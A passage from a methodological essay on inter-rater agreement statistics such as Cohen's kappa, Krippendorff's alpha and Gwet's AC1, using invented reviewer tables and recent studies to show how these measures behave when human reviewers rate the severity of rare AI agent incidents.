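AC1 calls for caution in incident review for two reasons. Gwet assumes that every answer given with certainty is correct, but reviewers who read the same misleading summary may be certain and wrong. AC1 also depends on how many categories the form offers, including ones nobody uses. If the invented form had a fourth level, "catastrophic", and both reviewers gave the same answers as before, AC1 would rise from 0.75 to 0.77. Kappa and alpha for unordered categories would not change.

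### Why the same answers give different numbers

| Statistic | Agreement expected by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | None assumed | 0.81 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.520 | 0.60 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.520 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered | 0.519 | 0.61 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.240 | 0.75 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ranks | Uses distances | 0.70 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Uses distances | 0.71 |

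AC1 is 0.15 higher than kappa only because its estimate of chance agreement is 24%, while kappa's is 52%. The gap tends to widen when one answer is rare, and statisticians disagree about which measure is misleading in that case. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time, and their answers gave a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846.

Another reason quadratic weighted kappa exceeds ordinary kappa is that most of the disagreements were near misses. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) recommends reporting both an unweighted and a distance-based measure for ordered scales, because the difference between them shows whether reviewers tend to land one level apart or at opposite ends. This is good advice for severity ratings, although a near miss between "minor" and "serious" may still determine whether anyone else sees the case.

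Chance-corrected measures can also be low because the cases hardly differ. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators scored explanations of German fact-checks from 0 to 10. Their coherence scores were within one point of each other 92% of the time, yet alpha was −0.043. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of the scores. Alpha compares how close two scores for the same item are with how close two scores for different items are, and there is little difference between the two when almost every explanation earns a similar score. On the six qualities the researchers tested, AC2 ranged from 0.653 to 0.877 and alpha never exceeded 0.419.

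By choosing among statistics, a developer could report any figure from 0.60 to 0.81 for the same answers from the two invented reviewers. Naming the main statistic in the test plan, before anyone has seen the results, removes most of that freedom. Publishing the table of counts removes the rest, because anyone can then calculate the other statistics.

### How uncertain the result is

Another 200 cases from the same queue would have given a somewhat different kappa. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how different. For a quick approximation, calculate the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, by taking the square root of O(1 − O) / n and dividing it by 1 − E:

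√(0.81 × 0.19 / 200) / 0.480 = 0.058

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.604, from about 0.49 to 0.72. This shortcut treats E as known exactly. A longer formula that Gwet reproduces also allows for the uncertainty in E, and gives a standard error of 0.055 and an interval from 0.50 to 0.71. Gwet's own formula for AC1 gives an interval from about 0.67 to 0.83.

Halving the interval's width requires four times as many cases, so this developer would need 800 cases and 1,600 readings. A team that completes 50 readings a week would need 32 weeks.

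The other common method is resampling, or bootstrapping, which needs no formula for the standard error:

1. Draw 200 cases at random from the 200 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate the statistic on the new set.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and sort the results.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the interval.

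Each draw has to take a whole case with all its answers. Drawing A's answers separately from B's would destroy the agreement the test is meant to measure. The developer should also draw all transcripts from one runaway agent together, or the interval will be too narrow. If the test oversamples suspected incidents, the developer should draw separately from the suspected incidents and from the other cases, then apply the sampling weights each time. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff considers resampling necessary for alpha because its distribution is unknown.

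The standard-error formulas are unreliable for small tests in which most cases belong to one category. In a simulation by Gwet, 95% of the cases belonged to one category and two raters made occasional random errors. With 20 cases per test, the usual formula gave on average only about a fifth of kappa's true variance (the square of the standard error). With 100 cases it was nearly right. The problem is worse when raters agree on every case. For a result like Bajaj's 20 matches in 20 cases, both the formula and resampling give an interval from 1.00 to 1.00, because the sample contains no disagreements. The exact lower limit on the raw agreement rate, about 83%, better reflects the uncertainty.

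These intervals also describe only the reviewers who took part. Gwet (2008) notes in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* that the usual variance formulas account for the sampling of cases but not of raters. A developer that tests two reviewers to draw conclusions about its team of twelve should expect more uncertainty than the interval of 0.49 to 0.72 shows, and with only two people it has no good way to estimate how much more.

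Some papers report that agreement was significantly better than chance. As Cohen pointed out in 1960, that is a very low standard for trained reviewers working from a written rulebook. The interval here is well above zero, so it is more useful to check whether its lower end would be acceptable.

### What counts as good agreement

In 1977, Landis and Koch proposed the best-known scale for interpreting kappa. It labels values up to 0.2 "slight" agreement, up to 0.4 "fair", up to 0.6 "moderate", up to 0.8 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". AI researchers still use versions of the scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that values above 0.6 are generally considered acceptable and those above 0.8 strong.

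The invented kappa of 0.604 shows why verbal labels are a poor guide to agreement. It is "substantial" if the boundary is 0.60, as in Artstein and Poesio, but "moderate" if the boundary is 0.61, as in Caban's version. Its confidence interval also covers a good part of both ranges.

Krippendorff set stricter limits for content analysis, where researchers classify texts to draw conclusions from them. His 1980 textbook treated alpha above 0.80 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions. He was cautious about the lower limit even then, and later called 0.80 itself "a pretty low standard". The two invented reviewers score 0.61 if the developer ignores the order of the categories, which is too low even for tentative conclusions, and 0.70 if it treats the categories as ranks, which is high enough. The developer should not judge their AC1 of 0.75 by these limits,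 because Krippendorff set them for alpha, which models chance agreement differently.

Neither scale takes any account of what a mistake costs. Landis and Koch wanted shared words for describing agreement, and Krippendorff wanted data solid enough for research. A safety team has to worry about the particular case in which a reviewer calls a serious incident minor and the agent keeps running. Most of the statistics can't even register where such cases fall. Here is a second invented pair of reviewers:

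| | D: none | D: minor | D: serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: none | 125 | 5 | 4 | 134 |
| C: minor | 5 | 35 | 10 | 50 |
| C: serious | 5 | 9 | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 135 | 49 | 16 | 200 |

C and D agree on 162 cases and have the same totals as A and B, so percent agreement, both kappas, alpha for unordered categories and AC1 are the same for the two pairs. Landis and Koch's scale therefore gives both pairs the same label. But A and B both answered "serious" in ten cases, and C and D did so in only two. If 16 of the 200 cases really were serious, at most two of them could have been caught by both C and D. Quadratic weighted kappa is lower for C and D (0.60) than for A and B (0.71), but a reader who saw only that statistic would not know why.

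Caban proposes minimum values that rise with the stakes. For alpha, they are 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 where a score is used to decide on deployment or in a report to a regulator. Requiring more agreement when the stakes are higher is sensible, but the numbers are conventions adapted from Krippendorff's. C and D show that a team could meet any of them while disagreeing about most of its serious incidents.

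### How often researchers misuse these statistics

Caban, of the software company Red Hat, also reviewed 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on evaluating AI agents and on related methods of judging AI output. He judged that 44 of them, or 80%, misused agreement statistics or left them out. Of these, 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters, and five gave only percent agreement. Another 11 used a statistic that didn't fit the study's design. The other two used a suitable statistic but gave no basis for calling the result good.

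The 80% is not an estimate for the field as a whole, because Caban picked papers from nine categories to cover the main ways of going wrong. One category was papers whose statistic did not match their design, and he acknowledges that selecting papers this way inflates the rate. Five of the papers involved no rating, and leaving them out gives 39 of 50, or 78%. Several of the 26 papers without a statistic score agents with a fixed software test, so they have no second rater to compare. Failing to check whether the test is right is a weakness, but it seems a stretch to count it as misuse of an agreement statistic.

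The review's own reliability is mixed. Caban classified all 55 papers himself, then had three language models from different companies do the same without seeing his answers. The four raters reached an alpha of 0.834 on which statistic a paper had calculated, but 0.549 on whether the paper had used it correctly, which is below the 0.67 he requires for exploratory work. Their estimates of the misuse rate ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Caban was the only human rater, and 8% to 10% of the passages the models quoted as evidence could not be found in the papers.

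He therefore puts more weight on the simpler finding that 26 of the 55 papers report no chance-corrected statistic. By his own categories the number looks closer to 31, because five more papers report only percent agreement, which isn't corrected for chance.

The mistakes Caban describes are not equally harmful. Five papers applied an unweighted kappa to an ordered scale. In the first invented table, the choice between unweighted and weighted kappa makes the difference between 0.60 and 0.71. Other papers combined Cohen's kappas from many pairs of raters when they needed a measure for the whole group. Caban calls Cohen's kappa mathematically invalid outside its two-rater design, but Artstein and Poesio found that the gap between kappa and the pooled measures is usually small and shrinks as the number of raters grows. An incident team should probably first make sure that its statistic accounts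 for the order of its severity levels.

Researchers may keep choosing kappa partly out of habit. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, suggests that they do so partly because statistical software offered few alternatives. That reason is weaker now that there are free packages for alpha and published formulas for all of these measures.

### Which statistic to use

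The choice of statistic depends mainly on who reads each case and whether the categories have an order. A developer that asks about both type and severity will need a separate statistic for each.

| Test design | Statistic | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Any test | Percent agreement and the full table of counts | Rises when categories merge or one answer dominates |
| Same two reviewers on every case, incident type | Cohen's kappa | Partly excuses a difference in strictness |
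| Same two reviewers on every case, severity | Quadratic weighted kappa | Result depends on the weights |
| Changing reviewers, equal number per case, incident type | Fleiss' kappa | Does not accept missing answers |
| Unequal number of reviewers or missing answers, incident type | Krippendorff's alpha, unordered | Cases with one answer drop out |
| More than two reviewers or missing answers, severity | Krippendorff's alpha with chosen distances | The rule for ranks can shrink disagreements about rare, serious cases |
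| Nearly all answers fall in one category | AC1 alongside kappa or alpha | Unused categories raise it, and Krippendorff's cut-offs do not apply |

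## Measuring agreement when serious incidents are rare

In most incident queues, reviewers rate nearly every case "not serious". Two reviewers can then agree on almost all cases and still disagree about most of the ones that either considers serious. The choice between kappa and AC1 also matters most when serious incidents are rare.

In the following invented example, reviewers E and F each classified the same 1,000 flagged cases without seeing the other's answers.

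| | F: serious | F: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: serious | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| E: not serious | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

E and F agreed on 970 cases, or 97%. In 965 of those, neither saw a serious incident. At least one answered "serious" in 35 cases, and both did in only five.

Kappa is 0.23 because each reviewer answered "not serious" 98% of the time. They would therefore agree in 96.1% of cases by chance, and their actual agreement of 97% is only slightly higher. AC1 estimates chance agreement at 3.9%, which gives a score of 0.97. If a developer reported only AC1 or the percentage agreement, its reviewers would appear very consistent, even though they disagreed about 30 of the 35 incidents that at least one of them called serious.

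### Positive and negative agreement

Positive agreement is agreement calculated only on the category of interest, here "serious":

positive agreement = (2 × both) / (2 × both + only E + only F) = 10 / 40 = 0.25

E and F gave 40 "serious" answers between them, and 10 of these matched the other reviewer's answer. So when one of them calls a case serious, there is a 25% chance that the other does too. Negative agreement is the same calculation for "not serious", which gives 1,930 / 1,960, or 0.98. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting the two figures together in 1990, by analogy with sensitivity and specificity. The analogy is imperfect because a serious incident that both reviewers miss counts towards negative agreement.

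If E and F had assigned their "serious" ratings at random, positive agreement would have been about 0.02. Correcting for this gives (0.25 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or 0.23, the same value as kappa. Positive agreement corrected in this way always equals kappa when both reviewers use the category equally often.

If there are more than two severity levels, the developer can merge all levels below "serious" before calculating positive agreement. Reviewers A and B had an overall kappa of 0.60, as did C and D, but positive agreement on "serious" was 0.63 for A and B and 0.13 for C and D. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises checking kappa for each category separately. Kappa for "serious" was 0.59 for A and B and 0.05 for C and D.

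For larger teams, let n be the number of people who review a case and m the number who call it serious. Positive agreement is the sum of m(m − 1) over all cases, divided by the sum of m(n − 1). A case that three of five reviewers call serious adds 6 to the numerator and 12 to the denominator.

### Why kappa falls as incidents become rarer

Kappa depends heavily on how many of the cases are truly serious. Take a different invented pair of reviewers, who both have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. They make their mistakes independently, so an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely. Only the prevalence changes from row to row:

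| Truly serious | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 86% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 89% | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. If 500 of 1,000 cases are serious, each reviewer labels about 425 as serious, 400 of them correctly. If only 20 are serious, each reviewer labels about 65 as serious, of which 16 are right and 49 are false alarms. The two reviewers share only two or three of those false alarms, so most of their "serious" labels don't match.

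A formula makes the dependence explicit. With P for prevalence and S for the share of cases that each reviewer calls serious:

kappa = P(1 − P) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / (S(1 − S))

At 2% prevalence this is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.75² / (0.065 × 0.935), or 0.18. Gwet derived a similar formula for raters whose sensitivity equals their specificity. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* discussed kappa's strong dependence on true prevalence in 1988. In *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, two rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 X-rays in each of two scenarios. Kappa is 0.63 when they see disease progression in 37% of the images, and lower when they see it in 80%.

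Comparing kappas from different months is therefore unsafe. Suppose a queue of 1,000 cases contains 20 serious ones, and the developer improves its filter so that it removes 800 of the harmless cases before review. Prevalence rises from 2% to 10%, and kappa rises from 0.18 to 0.46 with no change in the reviewers' sensitivity or specificity. In practice, the remaining harmless cases would probably be harder to classify, which would offset some of the increase in kappa.

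A more accurate team can have a lower kappa than a less accurate one if serious cases are rarer in its queue. A team with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 would have a kappa of 0.33 in a queue where 2% of cases are serious, while the weaker team in the table has a kappa of 0.56 in a queue where 20% are serious.

Oversampling suspected incidents also raises kappa. If 8% of the cases in a test are serious and the developer does not weight the cases, the reviewers in the table would score 0.42, more than twice their result in the 2% queue. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that nonrandom sampling can substantially bias estimates of agreement.

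Switching to AC1 doesn't solve the problem, because AC1 rises from 0.59 to 0.89 as serious cases become rarer. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* concludes that prevalence has little effect on AC1, but its curves assume that sensitivity and specificity are equal. Even under that assumption, with both at 0.90, AC1 rises from 0.64 at 50% prevalence to 0.77 at 2%, while kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.12. Gwet accepts that agreement measures inevitably depend on prevalence when sensitivity and specificity differ.

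Positive agreement also falls as serious incidents become rarer, so it is no better for comparing queues. The fairest way to compare two teams is to give them the same cases. To compare two months, a developer could at least draw the test cases the same way each month and report how often reviewers answered "serious" in each.

### The dispute over low kappa

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described the combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox. Byrt and colleagues responded in 1993 with prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which is what kappa would be if both categories were equally common and both reviewers used them equally often. With two categories, chance agreement is then always 0.5, and the formula becomes:

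PABAK = 2 × percent agreement − 1

For E and F this is 0.94. PABAK is just percent agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information about serious cases.

Gwet, who designed AC1 to avoid the paradox, illustrates it with two raters who classified 125 people as having or not having a trait. The raters agreed that 118 had it. In each of the other seven cases, only one rater answered "no". Agreement was 94.4%, but Scott's pi (Fleiss' kappa for two raters) was −0.03. Gwet finds this counterintuitive because such raters should have high reliability. But if "no" meant a serious incident, the raters would have disagreed on all seven cases that either of them called serious, and a score near zero would seem about right.

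Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that AC1 subtracts the wrong quantity. With two categories and a share p of answers in one of them, AC1 uses 2p(1 − p) as chance agreement, but this is the rate at which two unrelated raters would *disagree*. It shrinks as one category becomes rarer, so AC1 rises for the same level of agreement even though that level becomes easier to reach by chance. In their example, each rater answers "yes" for 90% of cases, and the two disagree on 20% of cases, the most those totals allow. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

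E and F's queue gives similar results. The table adds two worse pairs of reviewers:

| Invented pair | Percent agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 97% | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| E and someone who always answers "not serious" | 98% | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Two reviewers with 20 "serious" answers each, none in common | 96% | −0.02 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

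Percent agreement, PABAK and AC1 would all improve if F answered "not serious" every time without reading the cases, so none of them seems suitable as the main measure for serious incidents. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a scenario in which observers agree on only one of two categories. Kappa is negative in that scenario, while AC1 stays close to percent agreement. AC1's behavior is a fault if the category they never agree on is the one that matters.

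Some evidence favors AC1. When each rater in Gwet's simulation guessed on 5% of the cases, kappa came out 32% to 39% below the true reliability on average, and AC1 was within 1% of it. Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet defined true reliability using the model behind AC1, so AC1's closer match is unsurprising. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared measures on a million two-by-two tables and also found AC1 better than kappa. Its benchmark was the G index, which is identical to PABAK for two categories, so the comparison favored measures that follow percent agreement.

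AC1 is also steadier in small samples. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. They recommend AC1 when samples are small and one category dominates. But AC1 has very little room to vary when one category dominates. If two reviewers each call 20 of 1,000 cases serious, the lowest possible AC1 is 0.96, which occurs when they agree on none of the serious cases.

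Kappa's defenders say that a low value is correct. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts Gwet's view with that of Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that any measure has difficulty reaching high reliability in a very homogeneous population. On this view, E and F's kappa of 0.23 means that they are bad at picking out the few serious cases from the many harmless ones. Rare incidents also don't make a low kappa inevitable. The reviewers with a kappa of 0.18 at 2% prevalence would reach 0.75 if they raised their specificity from 0.95 to 0.999.

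This is a convincing defense of kappa as a description of how reviewers perform on a particular queue. It is less convincing if a developer wants to know how good the reviewers are, because the same table can have opposite explanations and agreement data alone can't show which is right. On Gwet's assumptions, E and F's queue contains about five serious cases, which both reviewers almost always recognise. Each reviewer also guesses on about 30 of the 1,000 cases and calls half of those serious. If instead the reviewers never raise false alarms, and each misses incidents independently of the other, the same answers imply 80 serious cases, of which each reviewer catches 20 and both miss 45.

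Landis and Koch's verbal labels for kappa make the dispute worse. Vach and Gerke object to using these labels for AC1, since AC1 is often much higher than kappa for the same answers. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also advises against it.

### Two studies from 2026

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The study is about scientific peer review, not AI incidents, but as with rare incidents, one answer dominated: the scientists considered most criticisms correct. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged the same criticisms.

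| Author of the criticism | Criticisms judged twice | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement on "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 | about 0.20 |
| AI | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 | about 0.54 |

The last column is inferred from the paper's counts. Scientists rated a criticism's significance only if they thought it was correct, and 470 of the 568 human-written criticisms have two significance ratings. The scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct for about 481 of the 568, so they must have agreed that about 11 were incorrect. They split on the other 87, which gives a positive agreement of 22 / (22 + 87), or 0.20.

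AC1 is nearly the same in both rows, but the scientists agreed much more about which AI-written criticisms were wrong than about which of the others were. "Incorrect" answers were only slightly more common for the AI-written ones (about 14%, against 10%), so prevalence probably explains little of the difference in kappa.

Kim and colleagues chose AC1 as their main measure because of the kappa paradox. They describe 0.81 as almost perfect agreement, which seems too generous. When one scientist called a human-written criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about one time in five. That may not matter much for estimating an average error rate over hundreds of criticisms, but incident reviewers have to decide about individual cases. The scientists had no training or calibration session beforehand, so a trained team might agree more often.

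*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) is closer to incident review, since it uses social media commentary to track harms from AI. Two annotators checked samples from each stage of an automated pipeline and judged most of the output correct. The paper attributes its low kappas, which fell as low as 0.000, to the prevalence paradox, and concludes from AC1 and percent agreement that reliability was strong. But kappa was exactly zero in samples where one annotator gave every item the same answer. Those samples provide no evidence that the two annotators could agree on an error, because one of them never reported any.

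### Reporting results from a few serious cases

A developer should publish the full table along with positive and negative agreement. Kappa is a useful addition, and reporting AC1 does little harm if it appears alongside them. The table is necessary because positive agreement doesn't show whether one reviewer is stricter. If E had given all 30 of the "serious" answers that the two reviewers didn't share, E would have called 35 cases serious and F only five. Positive agreement would still be 0.25, and kappa would hardly change, at 0.24.

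The other problem is uncertainty. Although E and F read 1,000 cases, their positive agreement depends only on the 35 that at least one of them called serious. Both called five of those 35 serious, a share with an exact 95% interval of about 5% to 30%. If q is that share, positive agreement is 2q / (1 + q), so its interval is about 0.09 to 0.46. The interval for kappa is about 0.06 to 0.41. AC1's is much narrower, at 0.96 to 0.98, mostly because AC1 reflects the 965 cases that neither reviewer called serious.

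Positive agreement is even less stable in smaller tests. In a random sample of 200 cases from this queue, E and F might both call one case "serious", and each might call three others serious that the other did not. Positive agreement would again be 0.25, but it would be zero if they had disagreed about the shared case, and 0.44 if they had agreed that one of the other six was serious.

To estimate positive agreement to within about 0.1, this developer would need roughly 110 cases that at least one reviewer calls serious. Finding them would take about 3,100 flagged cases and more than 6,000 readings, or over two years at 50 readings a week. Oversampling suspected incidents or pooling several tests that used the same rulebook would shorten the work.

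With fewer than perhaps ten such cases, it seems better to report the counts than a percentage. "Both reviewers answered 'serious' in one of the seven cases where either did" is hard to mistake for a precise estimate. A senior reviewer could also read every disagreement, and may learn whether most are false alarms or incidents that one reviewer missed. This is feasible even for E and F's 30 cases.

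## How much reviewers disagree in practice, and how to reduce it

E and F are invented, but real reviewers also disagree. Researchers who classify public reports of AI incidents often reach only moderate agreement, even with written definitions. How a developer should respond depends on why its reviewers disagree, since a clearer rule won't help if they disagree because logs are missing.

### The MIT pilot

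The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, uses a language model to classify reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mainly on news coverage. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the tool. In spot checks, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents. That figure comes from comparing the tool with one person's rating, so it doesn't measure how closely two people would have agreed.

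MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) supplies the missing comparison. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the raw reports on 10 incidents. Seven of these came from the tracker's seven risk domains, one from each, and the other three from the most common domains. The reviewers followed the same instructions as the model and were not to use outside knowledge. They classified every incident in five ways:

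| Taxonomy | What the reviewers chose | Ratings per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | How serious the harm was, for each of 10 types of harm | 10 |
| EU AI Act risk level | A tier under the EU's main AI law, from minimal to unacceptable | 1 |
| Causal | Who or what caused the harm, whether it was intended, and when it arose | 3 |
| Domain | One of seven broad kinds of risk | 1 |
| Subdomain | One of 24 narrower kinds | 1 |

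Agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for EU risk level. MIT suggests that the reviewers' different experience, incomplete reports and the need for judgment all contributed. Any one incident probably involves only a few of the 10 types of harm, so most severity ratings may sit at the bottom of the scale. This tends to lower kappa and may also help explain the low severity figure.

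The two reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on one label for each rating. MIT compared eight language models with these consensus labels. On the causal taxonomy, every model matched the consensus more often than the reviewers had matched each other, and several models also did at least as well as the reviewers on severity and domain. On EU risk level, however, four models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict.

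To fix this, MIT had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read all the models' reasoning, especially for ratings that differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. MIT tested each clarification alone and then all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies. MIT concludes that language model classification has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline".

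Ten incidents are too few to support that conclusion. One changed answer moves the share of matches by 10 percentage points, as MIT points out. If two raters match on seven of 10 incidents, the 95% interval for their true rate of agreement runs from about 35% to 93%. The severity result is based on 100 ratings, but they come from the same 10 incidents and the same two people, so they provide much less information than 100 separate cases would.

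Revising the prompt on the same incidents used to test it also inflates the measured agreement. Suppose six versions of a prompt are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of producing the consensus label for each incident. The best of the six would match the consensus on about seven of 10 incidents, on average, through luck alone. Real versions tend to succeed and fail on the same incidents, which makes the effect smaller. But Opus 4.6 had also read the disagreements before proposing its changes, which could inflate agreement further. MIT plans a larger study and will set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

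MIT's method would also favor the models even in a large study, because it compared the reviewers with each other but the models with the consensus. Suppose the consensus on a yes-or-no question is always right, and two reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently. They will agree on 68% of cases (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). A model that is right on only 68% of cases would equal this human baseline, even though each reviewer is right on 80%. Comparing the model with each reviewer's original answers would be fairer.

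### Other studies of AI incidents

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) asked raters the narrower question of whether an incident fits a precise description, such as a self-driving vehicle causing injury or damage. They want to track whether particular harms are growing. An incident fits if it involves both the subject and the harmful event in the description. Three people rated incidents for the question about vehicles, and four for a question about chatbots and self-harm.

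The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.56 for vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. Raters agreed well on whether the harmful event had occurred (0.80 and 0.87) and less well on whether the incident involved the right subject (0.67 and 0.51). An incident team could split its questions in the same way. Then, if reviewers disagree about whether an agent exceeded its limits, the team can see whether they disagree about what the agent did or about what the limits were.

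In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two people classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. The researchers measured agreement on a random sample of 150, using the answers given before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it. The two people disagreed most over categories with contested boundaries, such as improper use and malicious use. Telling those two apart requires judging motive, which incident reviewers also struggle to do.

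The two coders also flagged incidents in which a bad outcome was plausible but could not be confirmed from the report. Kappa for this flag was 0.58. Reviewers of near misses have a similar task, since they also rate harm that may never have happened. Jiao and colleagues treat the flags as indicative only and call every finding about failures provisional, which seems sensible for labels that are only moderately reliable.

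A large number of labels doesn't help if one person assigned them all. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared a security community's ranking of language-model risks with 6,639 incidents that three models had classified. One reviewer labelled 1,200 of the incidents from their text alone, then saw the models' votes and chose a final label. The first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, and the final label overrode the consensus in 553 cases (46%).

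If the 75% covers all 1,200 incidents, the reviewer initially disagreed with the models on about 900 and, on balance, switched to the models' answer on about 350 of them. Some of those changes were probably corrections, and others may reflect the influence of the votes. Lambros and Wilson attribute the high rate of disagreement to ambiguous categories. That is plausible, but with labels from only one person, we can't tell whether the categories were ambiguous or the reviewer read clear ones in an unusual way. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that they need a second adjudicator. They also tried their categories on 46 separately collected incidents involving AI agents, and reproduced only 26% of the existing labels.

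| Study | Human raters | Cases | What they judged | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 2 | 10 | Harm severity; EU risk level | Weighted kappa 0.31; 0.56 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | 3 and 4 | Samples for two questions | Whether an incident fits the question | Average kappa 0.56; 0.68 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 2 | 150 | Category of harm; failure; worst-case flag | Alpha 0.73; 0.67; kappa 0.58 |
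| Lambros and Wilson | 1 | 1,200 | 20 risk categories or none | Impossible with one rater |

These teams used different statistics, categories and mixes of cases, so ranking them would be a mistake. Still, every figure in the table is below 0.80, the level Krippendorff treated as good, and the lowest is for severity, which matters most for escalation.

### Consistency over time

*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people repeat their own classifications, which none of those four studies did. Three doctors and three nurse practitioners rated 500 readings that patients had taken at home with blood pressure cuffs, oximeters and scales, with three of the six clinicians rating each reading. They chose among four levels based on how soon someone had to act: within 60 minutes (emergency), within 24 hours (urgent), within 14 days (monitor), or no action. The company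 that built the AI system being tested ran the study.

On average, two clinicians gave the same rating 59.7% of the time. All three agreed on 42.8% of the readings and gave three different answers on 6.6%. Each clinician rated 20 of the readings repeatedly, and the share they rated consistently ranged from 55% to 95% across clinicians and averaged 75.8%.

The paper calls this pairwise agreement, but also states that each clinician saw the 20 readings five times. If a reading counted as consistent only when all five answers matched, the 55% is less alarming than it looks, because any two of that doctor's answers to the same reading would have matched 73% to 82% of the time. This range assumes that the answers to a reading never covered more than two levels.

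This kind of inconsistency limits how often reviewers can agree with each other. If two reviewers each repeat their own answer on 80% of cases, they can't be expected to match each other on more than 80%, even if they share the same standards. If a developer's reviewers agree much less often than that limit allows, it should look for differences between them. If they are close to the limit, aligning their standards won't help much, and it may be better to have two people read each case.

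The clinicians differed widely in how often they called a reading an emergency. Of the 250 readings that each rated, one clinician called two emergencies (0.8%) and another called 40 (16.0%). They did not all rate the same readings, but chance differences in the patients could hardly explain a gap that large. One nurse practitioner caught 20 of the 21 cases that two colleagues had both considered urgent or worse, but used "emergency" for only one of the eight cases that both had called emergencies. That nurse evidently noticed the worrying readings but set a much higher threshold for calling them emergencies.

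The repeated readings all fell within one study, so they show short-term inconsistency but don't show whether standards drift over months. The clinicians' median time per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds, while a reviewer needs far longer for a long agent transcript and may remember it when reviewing it again.

In a public incident report, a journalist has usually already picked out what went wrong and described the harm, but may have left out technical details. A developer's internal transcript records the agent's actions in order but often stops before the consequences are known, and most flagged transcripts contain no serious incident. Reviewers working from logs should therefore find it easier to agree on what an agent did, but may find it harder to agree on severity. A developer therefore has to measure agreement among its own reviewers rather than borrow a figure from any of these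 studies.

### Diagnosing disagreement

The table of counts is a good place to start because it shows which categories reviewers confuse. In the earlier invented test, reviewers A and B disagreed on 38 cases, 26 of them between "none" and "minor". C and D also disagreed on 38, but 28 of those involved "serious", so they need help with serious incidents straight away. A and B may need a better definition of a minor incident, but this can wait if neither rating leads to any action.

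The developer can then compare how often each reviewer answers "serious". C and D each did so 16 times, so they are equally strict but pick different cases. If one reviewer's "serious" cases were a small subset of the other's, the two might rank the cases in much the same order but use different thresholds for "serious", and agreeing on a threshold could remove most of the disagreement.

Small differences in strictness can arise by chance. If two equally strict reviewers disagree on 12 cases, there is about a one in seven chance that one of them will be stricter in at least nine. Comparing the strictness of reviewers who have read different cases is fair only if the developer assigned the cases at random.

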